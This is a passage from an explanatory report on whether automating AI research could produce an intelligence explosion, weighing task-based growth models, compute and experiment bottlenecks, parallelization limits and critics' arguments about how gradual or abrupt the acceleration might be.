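Human work always limits research, but the limit keeps rising. The human share of tasks, A^(−μ), shrinks as technology improves but never reaches zero. Suppose each doubling of A halves this share and doubles the amount of AI labour. After ten doublings, people still do about one task in a thousand, but the limit set by their work has risen about a thousandfold, even with σ = 0.

The question is then whether it moves fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli derives two measures of this, each a version of the returns to research effort, r:

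efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

As in the equation from Chan and colleagues, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% improvement in technology increases AI labour by η% and reduces the human share by μ%. If both returns are above 1, each round of progress speeds up the next, and a software intelligence explosion follows. The smaller return determines how quickly progress eventually accelerates.

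Neither greater efficiency nor the ability to do new tasks is enough by itself. If AI gets more efficient but learns new tasks slowly, the tasks still done by humans take up a growing share of the effective cost of research until they determine how fast research goes. If AI learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

The earlier threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, with about 99.6% of the work automated, was calculated for a fixed human share. If the human share keeps shrinking, self-sustaining acceleration depends on how quickly it shrinks and doesn't start at any particular percentage.

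*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy. In the model, automated research in one sector raises productivity in others, and the extra output pays for more research and more chips. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in this model if new tasks are automated fast enough.

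*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column on the paper, starts with an economy without bottlenecks (σ = 1). In that economy, automating 8% of the tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. With bottlenecks, the boost fades because each additional AI worker on the same tasks contributes less. Automating more tasks can offset this by giving those workers more useful work.

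The 13% figure leaves out bottlenecks, so it is not a forecast of when AI research will take off. The same is true of their most striking simulation, in which output becomes infinite within six years after full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Growth can take decades to become dramatic if the feedback is only just strong enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also shows that such infinities require the time for one turn of the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero, which is a mathematical reason not to take them literally.

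Tadepalli's capability condition gives a rough threshold for "fast enough". If research inputs grow as quickly as staff numbers at leading AI companies have since late 2022, the human share has to shrink by more than about 28% a year with σ = 0.61, or 58% a year with σ = 0.

### What recent data imply

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly the share of tasks left to humans is shrinking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon of the best models doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025.

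To convert longer horizons into a smaller human share, Tadepalli estimated how much research work is in long tasks, using 96 of METR's tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. If longer tasks become rarer at the rate those data suggest, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Software progress accounts for about 46% of the growth in horizons, and more computing power in training accounts for the rest. With a fixed stock of chips, the human share would then shrink by about 69% a year, much faster than the capability condition requires.

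The evidence for that estimate is weak. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. If tasks of more than one hour are included, the estimate is that each doubling automates only 30% of what remains. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much of real research lacks. And the method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. Deciding to abandon a research direction might take an expert ten minutes, but it may not be among the first things AI can do well.

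For efficiency, Tadepalli averaged four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen. At that rate, AI would produce about 2.5 times as much research per chip each year as it did the year before.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval in simulations | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
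| Both above 1 (an explosion) | | | 49% |

The 49% comes from 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The four estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

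Uncertainty about σ matters much less for whether an explosion happens. Learning its true value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty. Even with σ at 0 and everything else at its central value, the capability returns would be about 1.35, still above 1. But σ strongly affects the shape of the rise, as the table of research capacity showed, so the same data can support an explosion while leaving open whether it would start gradually or suddenly.

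The model leaves out several things that could change either answer. It assumes that experiments use no computing power, so a shortage of chips for running them can't slow progress. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect superhuman judgement to drive much of the acceleration. Tadepalli also combined growth rates measured over different periods. Because some human work always remains in the model, Tadepalli considers it unsuited to studying the effects of full automation. The model therefore supports the gradual view only indirectly. It shows that acceleration can begin before full automation, but it doesn't rule out a large further effect once full automation arrives.

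A separate calibration suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A one-point rise in the index would have to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive to reach that threshold. They estimated the actual effect at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, and found evidence that it has been rising.

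The gradual view predicts a rise at this stage, because AI is helping more with each new model while people still do much of the work. Such a rise is weak evidence for that view, though, because Amdahl's law also allows some speedup during partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress could accelerate by itself only for a while, for example if AI agents lacked the judgement for some parts of research and human labour became the bottleneck.

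### How long the climb might take

The pace of AI progress could rise continuously, with no sudden jump, and still finish rising before most people notice. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) treats the length of the transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress separately from how much faster progress is at the end of it. According to the note, the transition could take anywhere from months to decades. The note also reports estimates of 2 to 20 times for the initial speedup in software progress, but calls them very speculative.

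Forethought gives two reasons why the transition is unlikely to be extremely sudden. AI would take over different tasks at different times, and each improvement takes time to feed into the next, including about three months to train a leading model. Both delays are shorter for software than for chip design or manufacture, because software research is less varied and entirely virtual, and its results can be used without building a new factory. There would probably be a series of transitions, starting with software. But if software progress became very fast, the resulting AI could then automate chip design and production quite suddenly.

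Forethought defines the start and end of the transition by comparing the effect of adding 1% more AI workers with the effect of adding 1% more people. The transition begins when the extra AI workers help a tenth as much as the extra people, and ends when they help nine-tenths as much. In Tadepalli's model, with 99 times as much AI labour as human labour and σ at 0.61, this runs from about 60% to 85% of tasks automated, and research capacity rises from about 9 to 47 times L. If time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, with more computing power as well as better software, the share of tasks left to humans would fall from about 40% to 15% in about five months. A company might train only one or two new models in that time, so the smooth rise in the model could look like two large steps in practice.

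Forethought's transition also ends well before full automation, so we can infer little from its length about how long the last few tasks would take. If the same pace continued, each tenfold cut in the human share would take about 11 months. Automation would go from 90% to 99% in just under a year and from 99% to 99.99% in just under two more. This pace matters most in the case that looked worst for the gradual view, where the AI workforce is very large and σ is near 0. Capacity would still rise a hundredfold between 99% and 99.99% automation, but over nearly two years. The rise is gradual only because AI takes over the remaining tasks a few at a time. If the last 1% is a single skill, such as judging which research directions are promising, one new model might acquire most of it at once.

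### How easily tasks and people can replace each other

The gradual view is strongest when σ is fairly high, but nobody has measured σ. Tadepalli took 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth. Similar models use values from 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily machines replace workers across whole economies. That is not much of a guide to how well many automated experiments can replace a good idea.

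The closest evidence from AI research comes from Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who estimated how easily computing power replaces research staff. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all the computing power that companies use for research, but about 0 when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The first figure would mean that bottlenecks hardly exist, and the second would mean that nothing can replace the scarce input. Both figures also concern computing power for experiments, whereas σ in Tadepalli's model concerns AI workers and people.

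Small differences in σ greatly change the ceiling on research capacity. When half of all tasks are automated, the ceiling is 2 times L at σ = 0, 4 times at 0.5, 6 times at 0.61 and 59 times at 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range. Someone who finds low values of σ more plausible should expect much more of the speedup to come late.

σ may also vary between tasks and over time. A company can replace careful planning with brute force when experiments are small and cheap, because it can simply run them all. It can't do this with a training run that takes months and uses most of its chips. A single average value hides this difference. If the tasks that remain longest are also the hardest to replace, the average would overstate how much of the climb comes early.

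The model also assumes that people move freely to whatever tasks AI can't do and are as productive there as anyone else. If everyone instead stays in their old job, the same equations give the following research capacities when there is 99 times as much AI labour as human labour.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.61, people move | σ = 0.61, people stay | σ near 0, people move | σ near 0, people stay |
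|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 68 | 21 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 78 | 100 | 1 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With σ at 0.61, most of the rise in capacity still happens by the time 99% of tasks are automated, although it starts later. With σ near 0, capacity doesn't rise until the last task is automated, and then it rises a hundredfold at once. For example, a research director who can properly assess ten projects a week still assesses ten however many proposals arrive, so the laboratory finishes no more projects than before. The hundredfold jump is bigger than the one Amdahl's law gives, because that law assumes the same staff work through each stage in turn and can use the time saved at one stage for the next.

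Real companies are somewhere between these extremes, because engineers who no longer write code can help much more with some of the remaining tasks than with others. If they moved to choosing experiments, they would add fewer researcher-equivalents than they do in the model.

When people can move to the tasks AI can't yet do, they make the last of those tasks harder for AI to take over. Davidson points out in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that if automating email leads people to spend more time coding, it then takes more AI labour to replace them at coding. Similarly, the first AI able to set research directions would help a company that still relied on three irreplaceable directors far more than one that had moved most of its staff into that work. The second company would gain little unless it could run enough copies of the AI to outdo all of those staff.

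## The case that people, experiments and time keep progress in check

On both the sudden view and the gradual view, AI research will go much faster once AI does nearly all of it. Some critics doubt that AI will ever do that much. Others grant that it might, but think research still wouldn't go much faster, because experiments need too much computing power or because research takes time however many researchers there are.

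### The work between the tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argued for a lasting human role in a September 2026 note on his aisnakeoil account. Anthropic had just published a chart of how much of its R&D work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan replied that they were confusing six different things, none of which guarantees the next: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) and an intelligence explosion.

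AI could take on more research work without progress accelerating abruptly. A researcher who asks an agent to write a training script and then checks every line has delegated the task without automating it. A laboratory could automate every research task and still need people to connect the tasks. Even a fully automated process might run many more experiments without producing better models much sooner.

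Narayanan's main prediction is that automating the tasks within a process will not automate the whole process. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Examples might be noticing that two teams' results contradict each other, or realising that a project is answering the wrong question. Narayanan therefore expects no discontinuity in most cognitive jobs, even when AI does all of the specified tasks.

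Narayanan's evidence comes from software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and on many teams. In 2025 many people hoped or feared that this would make output explode and engineers obsolete. But these companies and teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. Narayanan admits that this precedent doesn't guarantee the same result in AI research, but thinks it should be the default expectation.

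The software precedent is good evidence against the view that progress will leap when AI takes over coding. But it is little evidence about what happens when AI takes over the last task, because Amdahl's law also predicts only a moderate gain while people still do other essential work. The precedent is therefore consistent with a jump at full automation.

This report's definition of full automation includes the interstitial work of connecting tasks. If a company still needed people for that work, firing them would halt its research, so it would fail Cotra's test no matter how many tasks AI did. Here Narayanan is mostly disputing whether companies will ever reach full automation. He argues separately that even recursive self-improvement would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI company.

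The interstitial work may not stay human, since some of it has already gone to AI. OpenAI's teams held office hours where colleagues informally helped each other with broken experiments, and coding agents have made much of that help unnecessary. But even some people who expect very fast progress think AI lacks something that jobs require. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, has argued that current models are less productive because they learn poorly, and that it is naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He and Narayanan disagree mainly about how long such weaknesses will last.

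How much research can speed up also depends on the amount of interstitial work. If AI can't speed that work up, research can go at most 5 times faster when it takes a fifth of researchers' time, and at most 50 times faster when it takes a fiftieth. In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating without full automation as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. Narayanan's conclusion therefore requires the human share to stop shrinking while it is still fairly large, and the software precedent doesn't show that this will happen.

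Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is good, because people can stay in control of AI if they oversee the process at enough points. He would rather regulators target the fully closed research loop than limit computing power. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. People might therefore choose to remain a bottleneck even after AI could do their work.

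This kind of bottleneck would be easier to remove than a technical one. Chan and colleagues point out that automating AI R&D would give a company a major competitive advantage, so some companies would be tempted to drop the human steps. If AI could already do those steps, the pace of research could jump as soon as a company dropped them, in which case keeping people involved would have delayed the change and made it more abrupt.

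Narayanan also argues that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He expects AI to make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. Organisations also aim for productivity rather than progress, because productivity is visible immediately and progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Aiming for the wrong thing is probably less of a problem for AI companies than for most sciences, since they can soon test whether a new training method gives a better model. But the worry about similar ideas applies fully to a workforce made of copies of one model.

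### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive figures for AI use translate into much smaller gains in progress, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and may itself require better AI.

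If Naam is right about that last point, AI could be helping researchers a lot even while its capabilities improve at a steady rate, because progress would have slowed without that help. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration puts the gains at roughly 9%, against a threshold of 15%, so strengthening the loop less than twofold would be enough to reach it. Chan and colleagues, citing the same work, think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

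AI progress could accelerate in a self-sustaining way after full automation even if the feedback loop from better AI to faster research is far too weak for that today. Suppose that returns to research effort, r, are 1.4, and that a 1% improvement in AI currently adds only 0.1% to effective research labour because people still do so much of the work. The strength of the loop is then 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, about a seventh of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. After full automation, a 1% improvement in AI adds 1% to research labour, so the strength rises to 1.4, which is enough for the loop to sustain itself even though ideas are as hard to find as before.

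Naam's argument about harder ideas is therefore more relevant to full automation than his estimate of the current loop. Forethought found that software progress had probably been faster than the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, which implies an r above 1. But Ho and Whitfill's estimates are consistent with an r below 1, in which case full automation could still bring a burst of progress that would later fade. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

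The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, called himself agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to the post, he wrote that AI would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most respects even without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) later doubted that the likelihood of an explosion is the right question for AI safety.

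### The AI 2027 ladder

The best-known forecast of very large speedups is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario. It divides the path to superintelligence into four milestones. For each one, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many times faster AI makes software progress, and how long people alone would take to reach the next milestone with a fixed stock of chips.

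| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speedup of software progress | Median time to the next milestone, people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no delay |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25 | 19 years |
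| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly above the best people | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task at a level vastly above the best people | 2,000 | – |

People alone would need well over a century to climb this ladder. With the speedups, the median forecast was about one year, with an 80% range of a few months to more than 70 years. These speedups apply only to software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growing computing power, so they expect AI progress as a whole to speed up by about half as much.

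The first multiplier already allows for bottlenecks. A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret them. Kokotajlo and Lifland looked for ways fast coding could save computing power or time. A company could give all its chips to its most urgent project, because it would no longer stop for weeks while people wrote code. The company could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruined the results, and test several things at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the size of each effect, adjusted downward because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and got about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

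For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave a speedup of 417 times, which they rejected as too high in favor of two other methods. The first started with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thinking, which they estimated would cut progress per hour to 22% of its usual rate. The overall speedup is therefore about 7. They then assumed 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best, and made another deduction for lack of diversity, which brought the speedup to 26. The second method adjusted answers from interviews with AI researchers and gave 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods used the same guess about the value of having only the best researchers, and all the surveys were small.

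Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such large speedups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work. Besides designing and running experiments, companies clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. They will probably also need new kinds of expertise as models become more complex. Newman calls a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection", because even one small activity that AI couldn't accelerate would make it impossible.

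Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that AI could also choose much better experiments, so that each one yields more progress. If writing and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all, Amdahl's law seems to limit the total speedup to 2. With much better experiments, the speedup can be greater than that. Newman accepted that this could happen with two factors that multiply, but he didn't accept that AI research as a whole works this way. He also expected the ability to choose excellent experiments to arrive late.

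Greenblatt replied in the comments that AI would do even the last few activities at machine speed. This follows from how the forecast defines its milestones. Each milestone is judged by the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that still slowed research down in one important activity would not yet count as a superhuman AI researcher.

This answers the objection to the multipliers, but it makes the milestones harder to reach. If a "superhuman coder" must match the best engineers at everything they do, including months-long projects with vague goals, it has to be a very general system. Newman responded that he might instead expect the milestones to take longer. As with Narayanan, the disagreement turned out to be about when full automation would come. Greenblatt added that anyone who still doubted the largest speedups should base their argument on computing power.

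Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues later gave that limit more weight in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). It treats computing power for experiments as a separate input and gives AI a much smaller effect on research before full automation. Part of this reduction corrected an error in the earlier forecast, which had ignored the growing difficulty of software research.

In the new model, an intelligence explosion depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Better coding helps less and less as chips for experiments run short. With the median inputs, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of the speedup would take 20% longer than the one before, so progress would not accelerate by itself. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. These results are a large change for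 a group known for forecasting fast takeoff. The change came mainly from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

An AI company can copy automated researchers as fast as its chips allow, but those researchers need more chips to test their ideas. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, while computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

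The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main constraint was the time and computing power needed for experiments, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They disagreed about how far better thinking could make up for this. One thought that people already choose experiments about as well as the noisy results allow. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could bring large gains.

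The five people interviewed expected small experiments to speed up most, because people spend more time coding them than running them. But some methods work only at large scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers improves GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2, so a company that tested the method only on small models could wrongly reject it. Five people are also too few to settle the size of the effect, and they all came from the interviewers' own professional networks.

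Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They assume that software quality A improves according to

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here K is computing power for research, L is research labour, and F combines the two into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall scale, and λ measures how much progress extra effort brings. The exponent φ falls as ideas get harder to find, and equals 1 − β in the notation of Chan and colleagues.

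Here σ again measures how easily one input makes up for a shortage of another, but the inputs are labour and computing power instead of different research tasks. After full automation, better software produces more research labour while computing power (K) stays fixed, so whether progress explodes depends on σ.

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | The usual condition, r above 1 |
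| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | A stricter condition, because only labour's share of research effort, 1 − γ, grows |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI help. So if σ is below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would not explode.

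Progress could still speed up a great deal at first. Suppose labour and computing power count equally at the start (γ = 0.5). Unlimited labour could then raise research effort at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold if σ is 0.8 and about 500-fold if σ is 0.9. Multiplying labour by 900, as in Forethought's interviews, would raise research effort 2-fold at σ = 0.5 and 16-fold at σ = 0.9. That is close to the range the researchers guessed, so their answers suggest that σ is below 1 but well above 0, although they were estimating the pace of progress, not research effort.

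Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies use 2% more computing power per employee when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, σ is 2. The estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power easily replace each other and a limited supply of chips need not prevent an explosion.

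However, this calculation treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. If researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, each test costs more as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore did a second calculation that replaced computing power with the number of large experiments it could pay for:

E = x × (computing power for research / computing power for training)

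The factor x measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. In this version σ was about −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient software doesn't remove this limit, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the models they have to resemble by the same proportion.

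Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and assumptions.

| Data or method | σ for computing power | σ for large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as all similar. But in the last row, even the first version's estimate falls below 1, where their own model rules out an explosion in practice. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude values slightly above 1, and at 0.89 research effort could still rise a few hundredfold before labour stopped helping. Even so, one reasonable change to the price data makes the more optimistic version's result ambiguous.

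The data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant in the data, apart from any change in x. The second estimate of σ therefore depends only on changes in the number of employees, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The first uses better data, but it changed completely when they took the size of training runs into account, which should have made no difference. Cheaper chips, higher pay and larger models also arrived in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

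The central disagreement is whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already make some predictions from very small models, and could probably learn to make better ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed x doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But if AI kept finding ways to raise x, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments, and the limit would keep rising.

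Better researchers might also get more from each experiment, but both versions treat all researchers as equally good. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher with one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first would progress about 6 times as fast. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of about 3. If AI continued to improve beyond the best people, research could speed up considerably with the same number of experiments.

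Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speedup would take. AI would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each one, avoid bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and run each with 1/25 of the computing power. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. By the same arithmetic, AI could achieve a tenfold speedup just by choosing experiments twice as well and learning five times as much from each.

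Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can now learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked. AI research partly shares this advantage, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology or robotics, the AI may have to wait for a physical experiment. A shortage of experimental data would slow progress in those fields without necessarily slowing AI research.

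### Training time and parallel work

Even with enough chips, some steps in building a model can't start until others finish. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends six months on research for each new model and then three months training it. If AI cut the research time to almost nothing, each model would still take three months to train, so new models would arrive at most three times as often. Each model could be a bigger improvement than the last, but the company could use a newly trained model to help build the next only about four times a year.

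Companies can partly avoid this wait. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, the additional training that follows the first long run. More efficient training also lets a company reach a given level of capability sooner. A tenfold gain in efficiency could cut a three-month run to about nine days, but the resulting model would be no better than the one the longer run would have produced. Training a better model would use up some of the time saved. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

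The need to work in sequence also limits how many researchers a company can use. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Yet standard models of research allow arbitrarily fast progress at any given moment if there are enough researchers.

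Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a limit to those models. The amount of research that gets done depends on either the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example of this technology. Adding more researchers than the technology can support achieves nothing until it improves.

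One limit on the speed of AI research is that many of an experiment's calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the chips get faster or researchers find a quicker method. This also limits the advantage of fast thinking, since a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person may still have to wait the same three days for a result.

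The other is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing and learn from one another's results. New copies of an AI start with everything the original knows, without years of education, and they can share code and records. Trammell therefore thinks that switching from people to AI could greatly raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together, and do so in one step. That would contribute to a jump in progress. But the limit would still exist, and a workforce that kept growing quickly might reach it.

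What happens next depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- **At least as fast as research labour grows:** the limit makes no difference, and the usual conditions for an explosion apply.
- **More slowly than research labour, but faster than technology in general:** an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- **Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth:** automation may raise the rate of progress, but progress does not keep accelerating.

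Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The results would show when additional agents start to duplicate one another's work, and how much it helps to give them better coordination tools. Researchers can test this while people still do part of the research, unlike many questions about full automation.

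Trammell himself expects automated R&D to produce a technological explosion, and thinks parallel work is one factor in when it happens. The limit applies mainly to adding researchers. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent or more varied. Copies of the same model currently share the same biases, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain, so he expects them eventually to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do.

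### Which limits would prevent an acceleration

A bottleneck can prevent research from continuing to accelerate after full automation without preventing an initial jump in its pace. If ideas get harder to find too quickly (r below 1), progress can jump at full automation but will then slow down. A shortage of experiments has the same effect if σ for labour and computing power is moderately below 1. If σ is close to 0, the shortage also prevents the jump, because the new researchers have almost nothing useful to do.

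If people must always do some AI research, full automation never happens, so it can't cause a jump. But progress could still keep accelerating unless the human share of the work stops shrinking or shrinks too slowly to sustain the acceleration. While that share is shrinking, human work delays the acceleration and may make it more gradual.

Training time mostly limits the maximum pace of progress. It would rule out the infinite growth discussed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, because each round of AI improving AI would still take some time. But progress could still become several times faster than today, especially if post-training kept improving models between the long training runs. Limits on parallel work have a similar effect, unless the technology for coordinating researchers improves very slowly.

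A lasting shortage of useful experiments therefore has the best chance of preventing an abrupt acceleration even if AI can do every researcher's job. The evidence for this is weak, because it depends mainly on the version of Whitfill and Wu's calculation with the poorer data. The limit also applies only to a fixed stock of chips, and companies keep buying more. Some of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected a company with abundant AI labour to use much of it to earn money for chips and to design better ones. Progress would then speed up as the supply of chips grew. That supply depends on factories and power plants, so it would probably grow over years rather than weeks.

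## Whether smooth capability curves can go with an abrupt change

Even if limits on chips and experiments allow a large speedup after full automation, the speedup could arrive gradually or all at once. Years of smooth progress beforehand would not show which to expect, partly because people use "discontinuity" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "discontinuity"

The plainest kind of abrupt change is a jump in capability, but few technologies develop like this. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as an example of normal development. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and they improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle without any great leap. Powered flight and nuclear weapons did arrive suddenly. Few people worked on flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. A fission bomb doesn't work at all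 until several breakthroughs are combined. Thousands of well-funded researchers work on AI, so a jump in its capabilities would probably have to come about the way the bomb did.

Another kind of abrupt change is a jump in the pace of progress. The same post argues that this does not follow from self-improvement alone. Today's AI speeds up research a little, and AI better than every human researcher would speed it up a great deal, but neither fact shows what happens in between. A jump also requires that AI just below some skill level can't accelerate research much, while AI just above it can.

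Some people call progress discontinuous when it is only too fast for institutions to keep up with. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave a chance of about 15% that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year, even without a sudden jump. He thought AI that can do all of them might not be much harder to build than AI that can do 20%. Whether progress is too fast depends on what has to keep up with it. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI could speed up both attack and defence in computer security. It could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

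Finally, a skill can improve smoothly and still have sudden consequences when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a research project has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than 1% of such projects. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A graph of its accuracy at single steps would show a small, steady improvement, even as the AI went from useless to dependable for whole projects.

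The automation argument predicts a jump in the pace of progress, and a threshold of this kind could produce it. AI gradually gets better at the last human task until research no longer has to wait for a person. The AI that takes over the task may be only slightly better than its predecessor, so the argument doesn't depend on a jump in capability. If the new pace is high enough, institutions will also fail to keep up with progress.

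### Two timelines to full automation

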